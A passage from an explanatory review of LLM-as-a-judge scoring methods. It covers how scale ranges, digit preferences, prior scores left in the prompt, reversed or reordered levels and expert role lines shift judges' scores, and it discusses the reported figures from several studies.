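The claim that judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, with 25 from each. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average score:

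| Benchmark and task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B: similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice: ethical decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen: toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval: news summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA: truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench: chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
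| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The scale from 0 to 5 came first overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its lead over 0 to 100 was only 0.013. The two scales' average errors differed by 0.4% of the range (11.1% against 11.5%). Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures.

Their temperature check suggests that such gaps are unstable. On the scale from 0 to 100, Gemini's agreement with the students was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at 1. That difference is larger than any gap between scales in the bottom row of the table, although that row averages six models and should fluctuate less than a single model does.

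The weak result for 0 to 10 may partly come from the students, who changed scales along with the models. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 than on either of the other scales. A different scale might therefore have performed best with a different group of people.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so the study also doesn't show that five or six distinct levels are ideal. They didn't test the common 1-to-5 scale either. When people have already rated some of the texts, giving the model the same scale makes the scores easier to compare, and these results give little reason to use a different one.

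A result from Li and colleagues indirectly supports the explanation that negative numbers cause much of the trouble with toxicity. They compared each model's scores for the same texts across the three scales, none of which had negative numbers. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.95 for toxicity, compared with 0.74 for chatbot answers. The support is only indirect because the texts and models differed from those of Jo and colleagues.

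### Preferences for particular numbers

Language models use some numbers much more often than others. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, when rating summaries from 1 to 100, gave scores of 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and hardly ever went below 60. A judge given a 100-level scale may therefore use far fewer levels in practice.

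Training data is one likely reason that models give some numbers more often than others. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in Dolma, a large collection of training text, compared with about 1 million times for "24 percent" or "26 percent". But the most common scores aren't always round numbers. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters rated the negativity of most political adverts as either 1 or 8, while other models gave other numbers most often.

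Training a model to follow instructions can also narrow the range of scores it gives. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models before and after this training. When the models rated translations from 0 to 9, the trained versions' scores often clustered around 8, even where human ratings were spread out. The versions without it used more of the scale, but in most cases their scores correlated less well with human ratings, so a wide spread does not show that scores are accurate.

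Such preferences can make the starting number matter. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of news summaries with five levels throughout but numbered the levels in four ways. The table gives Spearman's correlation with human ratings, which compares the order of the texts:

| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
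| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama gave most summaries a 4. The best numbering for Llama was among the worst for Qwen, so no choice of numbers suits every judge. Fujinuma reduced the problem by running a smaller model of the same family alongside the judge and partly subtracting the smaller model's preferences from the judge's. This raised Qwen's average correlation over the four numberings from 0.392 to 0.438.

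#### Correcting the preference with random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure a judge's preferences before it reads any text. They asked the model for a random whole number within the range of the scale, using ten wordings of the request, and recorded the probability of each number. A model without preferences would give every number the same probability. They then corrected the judge's probabilities for the real texts, which amounts to this formula:

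corrected p(y) ∝ p(y) · (u / q(y))^λ

Here p(y) is the judge's probability for score *y*, q(y) is its probability for the same number in the random task, and *u* is an equal share of the probability, such as 0.2 for five levels. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a judge gives a text probabilities of 0.3 for a score of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.2 for 5. In the random task, it chose 4 with probability 0.4, and 3 and 5 with probability 0.2 each. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of 4 relative to 3 and 5. After rescaling, the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The most likely score changes from 4 to 3, while the expected score falls only from 3.90 to 3.87.

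Asato and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The correction worked best when the request for a random number came after the rating instructions. With that order, the average Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries, from 0.563 to 0.617 for the relatedness of two sentences and from 0.619 to 0.715 for their similarity. Most of the gain for similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose from 0.755 to 0.776.

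The method barely improved scoring for the helpfulness of chatbot answers, raising the average from 0.130 to 0.138. People often gave these answers the top score of 4, while most of the models' scores clustered at 3. In the random task, however, the models rarely chose 3, so the correction made that score even more likely. A model can evidently overuse a score for reasons other than a bias toward that number.

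The preferences also changed with the scale's range and the task description, so a researcher would have to remeasure them for each new prompt. Choosing λ requires some texts with human scores, and the best value for those texts didn't always work well for others. When Asato and colleagues allowed λ values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation for summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314.

### An earlier score left in the prompt

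Numbers elsewhere in the prompt can also affect a score. Some prompts include a sample answer with its score, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that this score substantially affects the scores a judge gives. A similar problem can arise when software has a model revise an answer until a judge accepts it, if the score from the previous round stays in the prompt.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this in August 2026 with eight judges and 20 fixed texts. The judges gave scores from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. One prompt contained no history. Another presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. The full experiment made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a valid score. The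 table shows how the history changed the results:

| Judge | Average score | Acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in the average score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Both conditions used the same texts, so text quality cannot explain the drop. But nothing in the judges' input showed that the prior scores were random, and a real low score from an earlier reviewer would be some evidence of a flaw.

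It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the number itself, because the prompt with the prior score also added the attempt number. For one piece of creative writing, the size of the prior score made almost no difference. GPT-4.1's probability of answering 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, though, the score GPT-4.1 gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Putting an irrelevant number in the same place would help separate the effect of the score from that of the surrounding words. The researchers also didn't test prior scores of 4 or more, which might push new scores up.

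Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history didn't reduce its effect on the summary's score. The history lowered that score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard it and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step.

The warning worked better in a second test, which used real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against rules. The judge chose among three categories, and the history contained a wrong category instead of a low score. For 219 messages that the original system had classified correctly, this history lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the warning was added, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the history.

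The history also made existing mistakes harder to correct. Of 222 messages the original system had misclassified, GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% correctly without the history and 11.3% with it. A second judge is supposed to catch such errors, so its prompt should leave out the first judge's verdict.

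## The order and direction of the score levels

A list of score levels is also a multiple-choice question, in which the judge has to pick the option that fits the text. Each option has a label, a description and a position in the list. In an ordinary prompt these always go together, so the label 5 has the description of the highest level and comes last. If a judge gives too many 5s, you can't tell from the scores alone whether the label, the description or the position is the cause.

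Separating them takes several versions of the same scale. Here are four layouts of an invented three-level scale for worry:

| Layout | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 = calm | 2 = some worry | 3 = strong worry |
| Reordered | 3 = strong worry | 2 = some worry | 1 = calm |
| Renumbered | 3 = calm | 2 = some worry | 1 = strong worry |
| Renumbered and reordered | 1 = strong worry | 2 = some worry | 3 = calm |

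All four define the same levels. A judge that used only the descriptions would sort texts into calm, some worry and strong worry the same way each time, and a program could convert the digits afterwards.

Results from ordinary multiple-choice tests give some reason to doubt that judges work like this. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that models choose some answer letters too often. The imbalance hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B could label any option in the list. Removing the letters reduced the imbalance notably, which suggests that the letters themselves caused much of it. For two Llama 2 models, however, removing them slightly increased the imbalance on some tests.

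### Reversing the numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested what happens when "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". Seven judges scored texts from five benchmarks on the ordinary scale and on the reversed one. The researchers then mapped the reversed scores back:

mapped score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

A score of s on a reversed 1-to-5 scale converts to 6 − s on the ordinary scale. For example, a summary one step short of excellent should get a 4 on the ordinary scale and a 2 on the reversed scale, and 6 − 2 = 4.

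Each judge also scored the texts a second time on the ordinary scale, which gives a repeat baseline. The study's main measure compares two kinds of agreement:

flip agreement = share of texts with the same score on the ordinary scale and, after mapping back, on the reversed scale

floor agreement = share of texts with the same score on two runs of the ordinary scale

deficit = floor agreement − flip agreement

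This is the excess flip rate of Weng and colleagues, calculated from scores that stay the same instead of scores that change.

Two judges of news summaries show why the floor matters. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 had similar flip agreement, at 0.808 and 0.819, but reversal affected Gemma much more. When nothing changed, Gemma repeated its own score on 97.7% of texts and gpt-5.4 on 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 0.169 for Gemma and by only about 0.04 for gpt-5.4. Gemma ranked second of the seven judges on flip agreement and sixth on this deficit.

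The table gives the deficits for all the judges. SummEval contains the news summaries, BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for every question, and the other three benchmarks contain chatbot answers.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
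| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, 34 showed a deficit and 30 exceeded 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval also lay entirely above zero. The larger Qwen model had a bigger deficit than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. The MT-Bench figures are high partly because its ten-level scale makes exact matches harder.

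#### What the deficit can miss

When a judge is inconsistent, its deficit can be zero even though reversing the scale shifts its scores. Suppose a judge gives a text a 3 or a 4 with equal probability on the ordinary scale. On the reversed scale, after mapping back, it gives a 3 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.7, so its average score is 0.2 points higher. But two ordinary runs agree half the time (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5), and so do an ordinary and a reversed run (0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.7), so the deficit is zero.

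Repeating the reversed scale as well solves part of this problem. If the floor is the average of the two repeat agreements, the expected deficit for a text becomes:

expected deficit = ½ · Σ (p(s) − q(s))²

p(s) is the probability of score *s* on the ordinary scale, and q(s) is its probability on the reversed scale after the scores are mapped back to the ordinary one. The result is 0.04 in the example, and it is zero only when p(s) and q(s) are equal for every score. Squaring the differences makes small shifts look even smaller, so researchers should also compare the average scores.

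Kim and colleagues ran the extra repeat for gpt-4o-mini on some of the news summaries. The judge's scores matched 90.2% of the time when both runs used the ordinary scale, 86.6% when both used the reversed scale and 65.0% when one run used each. Averaging the two same-scale figures for the baseline, instead of using only the ordinary scale, lowered the deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points, so this judge's large deficit doesn't come from the choice of baseline.

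#### Which criteria suffered most

On the news summaries, coherence or relevance had the largest deficit for six of the seven judges, and factual consistency had the smallest. On BiGGen-Bench, theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) was among the three most affected capabilities for six judges.

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that scores are steadier when the judge can check a text against something outside it, such as the article behind a summary. There are clear exceptions. Safety was the second most affected capability even though its criteria are fairly explicit, and gpt-5.4's largest deficit on the summaries was for consistency. The number of borderline texts could also matter. If nearly every summary deserves the top score for consistency, a small change in the judge's thresholds will alter few scores.

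The study gives little evidence that more detailed level descriptions help. The prompts for JudgeBench and RewardBench describe only the two ends of the scale, "very poor" and "excellent", and the average deficits were 0.06 and 0.09. The BiGGen-Bench prompts describe all five levels, and the average deficit was 0.08. Since the texts also differ, a fair test would score the same texts with and without the middle descriptions.

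### Reordering the levels

Reordering the list of score levels changes only their positions, and each digit keeps its description. Xu and colleagues, who also tested the order of criteria, reordered the levels of a single criterion. The same six open-weight judges scored news summaries, stories and two sets of chatbot answers.

The researchers rotated and reversed the list of score levels, as they had done with the criteria. This produced ten versions, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and across these versions each level appeared twice in each position. If a judge gives a text a 4 whatever the order, it chooses each position in two of the ten runs, and the same is true of any other score. A judge with no preference for a position therefore chooses each one 20% of the time, however generous or strict it is.

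The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last places for the news summaries:

| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On all four collections, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B the last. Since every judge received the same prompts, the difference comes from the models. Gemma-3-12B's preference changed with the collection. It chose the last position more often than the first for stories (24.9% against 21.3%) but less often for one set of chatbot answers (19.0% against 23.1%).

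In an ordinary list the first level is 1 and the last is 5, so these preferences would make GPT-OSS-20B stricter and Gemma-3-27B more lenient. The size of that effect is uncertain because eight of the ten lists break the normal order, and a judge may rely less on position when the levels follow it.

To estimate how strong the preferences are, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which three things determine how attractive a level is:

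attractiveness = fit with the text + general preference for the level + preference for the place

The probability of choosing a level is proportional to the exponential of its attractiveness. The standard deviation of the place term was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. An advantage of 0.72 doubles a level's odds, because e^0.72 is about 2. A preference for a place therefore matters mostly when two levels fit about equally well, where it can turn an even choice between 3 and 4 into two-to-one odds. It has little effect when one level already fits a hundred times better than the other.

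For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest on scales with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Changing the temperature made no difference, and asking the GPT-OSS models to reason more did not reliably weaken it. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the average strength of the preference at 99% of its original value, and writing the levels as prose instead of a list raised it to 121%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%.

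The order of a scale also affects people's answers, but only slightly. In *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025) gave about 3,000 Dutch adults 15 questions on scales that started at either the high or the low end. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.567 when the scale started at the high end and 0.551 when it started at the low end, a difference of about 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The order had no significant effect on reliability or validity. People in this study leaned towards the start of the scale, whereas several of the judges favoured its end.

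### Letters, Roman numerals and scored examples

A team at the Chinese company Ant Group was using a judge to score a financial assistant when it found that adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. This led to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested five judges with several changes to the prompt. The researchers reversed or shuffled the list of levels, replaced the digits with letter grades from E to A or Roman numerals from i to v, and added reference answers with scores.

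The table gives the percentage of scores on BiGGen-Bench that differed from those with an ordinary list and no reference answer:

| Judge | Reversed list | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer with a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
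| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

The reversed list puts 5 first, but 5 still stands for the best answer. Most changes were small. With the reversed list, the scores that changed moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.2 levels.

These percentages overstate the effect of the format because the study did not measure how many scores change when the same prompt is rerun. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, also run at temperature 0, rerunning the prompt changed between 3% and 19% of the scores on BiGGen-Bench, depending on the judge. The 16.5% for GPT-4o with Roman numerals could therefore be mostly chance, though the 46.2% for Qwen3-8B with a reversed list is much harder to explain that way.

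#### Did unusual formats help?

Some judges agreed more closely with the reference scores when the format was unusual. Letters raised DeepSeek-V3's Spearman correlation on all four collections, for example from 0.519 to 0.535 on one with human ratings. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation on all four, and a reversed list raised Mistral's on three. But letters and Roman numerals lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation on every collection.

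The paper recommends deliberate departures from convention, such as reversed lists or letters, but advises against random orders, saying they harm every judge. The correlations don't fully support that advice. A random order raised GPT-4o's correlation on three of the four collections. On BiGGen-Bench it rose from 0.567 to 0.595, the largest gain of any format for that judge and collection. Many of the gains are small enough that chance could produce them, and for two of the collections the "correct" scores came from GPT-4.1 instead of people. Researchers should test an unusual format on texts with human ratings before using it.

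#### Reference answers

For every judge except Qwen3-8B, adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed more scores than any other format did. These changes aren't necessarily a bias, because an example of an excellent answer gives the judge new information. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral generally agreed better with human ratings when they had one.

When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to that score. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the number itself, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote a different reference answer for each level, so the text changed along with the score. Labelling the same answer 3 in one prompt and 4 in another would isolate the number's effect.

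### Does reversal test reading or habit?

Kim and colleagues interpret the deficits they report as failures to follow the meaning of the rubric. A judge may instead interpret the descriptions correctly but sometimes revert to "higher is better" because that convention has been so common in its training.

Older research shows that such habits can be strong. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that when the labels on examples were swapped, as when positive reviews are labelled "negative", only large models learned to follow the swap. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models trained to follow instructions mostly kept to the usual meanings, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels made them much better at following swaps. Those models are several generations old, and they had to infer the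 swap from examples, whereas a reversed rubric states it explicitly.

A preference for a particular digit is a third explanation. Suppose one judge takes the highest digit as the best even on a reversed scale, and another moves every digit one step towards 4. This is what they would do with five texts:

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Text E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level the text deserves | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
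| "Higher is better", reversed scale after mapping back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawn to 4, ordinary scale | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Drawn to 4, reversed scale after mapping back | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the first judge scores perfectly on the ordinary scale, its flip agreement is one in five. The second judge's is two in five. Both rates are low, but only the first judge has misread the scale, so its reversed scores rank the texts backwards. The second judge's reversed scores are lower on average but never rank a worse text above a better one.

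Kim and colleagues' results for the four open-weight judges look much more like shifted thresholds than like judges reading the scale backwards. Their appendix compares the average of one ordinary and one reversed run with the average of two runs in the same direction. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives the difference between the two directions. The reversed scores matched human ratings almost exactly as well as the ordinary ones, with differences in Kendall's tau below 0.01. The reversed scores' accuracy at identifying the better of two answers ranged from 0.75 percentage points below that of the ordinary scores to 2.65 points above it.

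Gemma had that highest figure on RewardBench, where its deficit was 0.222. If Gemma had read the scale backwards for a fifth of the texts, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it rose. The numbering still affected its scores, probably by moving the thresholds between levels. The paper doesn't give the same comparison for gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4, so some of gpt-4o-mini's large deficits could still come from reading the scale backwards.

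To test the digit explanation directly, one would have to measure each judge's digit preferences with the random-number method of Asato and colleagues, once with the ordinary rubric and once with the reversed one. If correcting for those preferences shrinks the deficit, the digits were part of the cause.

The effect of a description's position in the list also needs a separate test, because reversing the numbers can change the order of the descriptions. In BiGGen-Bench, the researchers swapped the descriptions between the numbers, so if the list still ran from 1 to 5, the best description moved from last to first. A design from survey research avoids this problem. In *The effects of changes in the order of verbal labels*, Betts and Hartley gave 130 children aged 9 to 11 six-point scales in four layouts, which combined both orders of the words with both orders of the numbers. The average score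 was 3.59 with the positive words on the left and 3.17 with them on the right. It was 3.47 with the highest number on the left and 3.29 with the lowest number on the left.

The four layouts of the worry scale at the start of this section follow the same design. Two use the ordinary direction and two use the reversed one, and within each pair every description appears once in each place it can occupy. Comparing the average scores of the two pairs therefore measures the effect of direction while balancing out the effect of place.

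An even stricter test would scramble the digits, for example 3 = excellent, 5 = good, 1 = fair, 4 = poor and 2 = very poor. No rule about higher or lower numbers would work, so the judge would have to look up each description. A second prompt could replace the digits with arbitrary symbols. If the judge did well with the symbols but badly with the scrambled digits, it would be able to read the rubric, and its errors would come from the digits' usual meanings.

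## Telling the model to be an expert

Many scoring prompts open by telling the judge who it is, as the Kent State prompt does with its expert psychologist. Such a role line contains no facts about psychology, no information about the text and no definition of a score level. It could still affect the scores in several ways, and each would leave different traces in the results:

| Possible effect of the role line | Agreement with human ratings | Mean score | Spread of scores |
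|---|---|---|---|
| The judge uses more of what it knows about the subject | Rises | Moves towards the human mean | Moves towards the human spread |
| The judge becomes stricter or more lenient | The order of the texts hardly changes | Shifts the same way for most texts | Changes little, unless scores pile up at one end |
| The style of the answer changes | No change if the judge gives only a number | No change | No change |
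| The extra words happen to shift the probabilities | Changes about as much with an irrelevant role | Rises or falls, depending on the wording | Rises or falls |

Several of these effects can occur together. Style, for instance, can influence the score when the judge writes out its reasons first.

Telling a judge to be an expert can raise its accuracy by making it stricter, even if it uses no more knowledge. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 100 writers as anxious when only 30 are. A role that lowers every score slightly could remove ten false alarms and raise accuracy by ten percentage points without changing how the judge ranks the writers. To separate knowledge from strictness, researchers need to report the mean score and a measure of ranking as well as accuracy.

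### Twelve prompts for one safety judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compared expert and neutral framing in 12 prompts for a safety judge. Six prompts gave the judge an expert identity, such as "senior AI safety evaluator", and six described only the task. Within each group, three prompts told the judge to check a reply claim by claim, and three told it to give one verdict on the whole reply. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

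The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied every prompt to replies from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of replies it called harmful, averaged over the six models:

| Structure and framing | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert | 6.6 | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 10.2 | 8.9 | 17.2 |
| Holistic, expert | 12.9 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
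| Holistic, neutral | 14.5 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

The expert prompts averaged 11.4% and the neutral ones 12.9%, so the expert identity made the judge slightly more lenient, if it had any effect. The expert prompt had a lower rate than the neutral prompt with the same column and structure in five of six pairs. But with only six pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 3.3 points lower to 0.3 points higher for the expert prompts. Nearly all the difference came from the claim-by-claim prompts, where it was 2.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the holistic ones.

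The wording mattered more. With the expert, claim-by-claim prompts, the judge called about 13% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful under the second wording and 33% under the third, a swing of 20.1 points. Across all 12 prompts, DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing, 24.2 points, while GPT-4.1's was only 2.1 points.

Zhang compares an average swing of 10.8 points within a condition to the 1.5-point gap between expert and neutral framing. This comparison overstates the difference, because each swing is the gap between the highest and lowest of three results in a model's most variable condition, while the framing gap is between averages. A fairer comparison uses the averages for the three wordings, which were 11.0%, 8.4% and 17.0%. That range of 8.6 points still shows a much larger effect from wording than from framing.

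#### Was the "seasoned specialist" stricter?

The third expert wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and Zhang suggests that phrases like this made the judge stricter. But the neutral version of the third wording, which had no role line, also produced high rates. Compared with the average of the first two wordings, the third raised the rate by 7.8 points with an expert identity and by 6.7 points without one, so at most about one point of the rise is specific to the expert prompts.

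The neutral instructions differ very little. The first claim-by-claim version has the judge evaluate replies "using claim-level decomposition", and the third has it "decompose and evaluate" them "at the claim level". This difference alone seems unlikely to have raised the rate from 10.2% to 17.2%. The cause may be the message that presents the request and the reply, which the paper's appendix describes but doesn't print.

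Most of the variation comes from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The share of replies to them that the judge called harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. A 39.6-point change in a quarter of the requests can shift the overall rate by 9.9 points, and the lowest and highest averages in the table differ by 11.9 points.

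The definition of harm fits copyright poorly, since a page of song lyrics isn't "actionable information" the way weapon-making instructions are. The judge's treatment of replies containing copyrighted text may therefore have depended on small differences in wording. Adding a sentence about such text to the rubric might stabilise the results more than any choice of role.

The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate. It also doesn't report how many verdicts change when the same prompt runs twice. Chance is unlikely to explain why the third wording gave the highest average in all four conditions, but it could contribute to the small difference between expert and neutral framing.

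### Psychologists, psychiatrists and annotators

In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) told GPT-4o to rate the Big Five traits "as a social psychologist", on a scale from −0.5 (the trait does not apply) to +0.5 (it does). The texts were stream-of-consciousness essays by 2,347 students and Twitter messages by 294 people. The researchers ran each prompt four times and averaged the scores to reduce random variation.

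They then added material to this prompt, one kind at a time: the items of the BFI-44 or BFI-10 questionnaire, 100 adjectives that describe the traits, another list of descriptive words, or six facets per trait. The table shows how well the scores correlated with self-reports for the basic prompt and the one with facets:

| Trait | Essays: basic | Essays: facets | Twitter: basic | Twitter: facets |
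|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Openness | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The highest correlation in the table is 0.28, well below the 0.40 that *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* gives as the top of this study's range. Adding facets hardly affected the essay ratings. It somewhat improved the Twitter ratings for agreeableness and conscientiousness, though with 294 people these gains could be partly due to chance. The questionnaire items and word lists gave almost the same results as the basic prompt. GPT-4o's training may already have covered what the traits mean, so that definitions added little.

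The role was the same in every version, so the study can't show whether it helped. But comparing the study with the Kent State test, which also made the model a psychologist, suggests that this role doesn't push neuroticism ratings in a fixed direction. GPT-4o overestimated neuroticism in the essays by 0.39 on a scale with a range of 1, and underestimated it in the Kent State interviews by almost a full level on a five-level scale. The differences in texts and scales evidently mattered more than the shared role.

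Roles can also affect personality ratings by changing the text the judge rates. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Peters and colleagues in which GPT-4 talked with people before rating their personality. When its role in the conversation was to assess them, its ratings correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 to 0.45 on average. The correlations were lowest when it acted as a neutral assistant, probably because a model trying to assess someone asks more revealing questions. A role line can't help in this way when the model rates a finished text.

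#### A psychiatrist rates depression

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tests the role line more directly. In the study, 11 open models read 189 interviews and rated eight symptoms on the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. A total of 10 or more counted as a positive screen. One prompt told the model to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, and another told it that it was an experienced psychiatrist.

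This is almost a minimal pair, but the psychiatrist version also mentions clinical judgement and drops an instruction to use only the interview. The table shows the percentage of screening decisions that changed when Lin altered one part of the set-up. Each figure is the median over many pairs of set-ups:

| What changed | 189 interviews | 86 new interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist role added | 7 | 6 |
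| Model answers as if it were the participant | 8 | 8 |
| Letters instead of digits as answers | 13 | 12 |
| Meaning of the letters reversed | 20 | 26 |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21 | 23 |
| Different model | 35 | 35 |

These figures vary very little by chance, because Lin calculated the scores from the models' token probabilities instead of sampling answers. When the same prompt was rerun for 500 decisions based on a single overall rating, only one decision changed. The psychiatrist role therefore had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the choice of model or the rule for unmentioned symptoms.

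A 7% change could still matter to the people concerned. In another analysis, Lin selected the 57 participants with the highest scores under each set-up, the same number that screened positive on their own questionnaires. Adding the psychiatrist role changed 8% of the decisions about whom to select, which amounts to replacing seven or eight of the 57 people. These results don't show whether the new selections were better or worse.

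The study also suggests that wording mostly affects how strictly the model scores. Across the five versions of the instructions, differences in wording explained 7.7% of the variance in scores, while the interaction between wording and participant explained only 0.3%, so a new wording tended to raise or lower all participants' scores together. But one version changed the scoring rule rather than the role, by telling the model to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent, so this analysis doesn't isolate the effect of telling the model to be a psychiatrist.

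#### Removing one sentence

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, come closer to a minimal pair. They had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B label whether interviews about a person with a mental health problem contained stigma. The prompt called the model a "competent annotator" of such stigma. In one check, they removed only this sentence from the prompt.

A separate check of the translations kept the role line and used the same number of runs, ten, so its English results provide a comparison:

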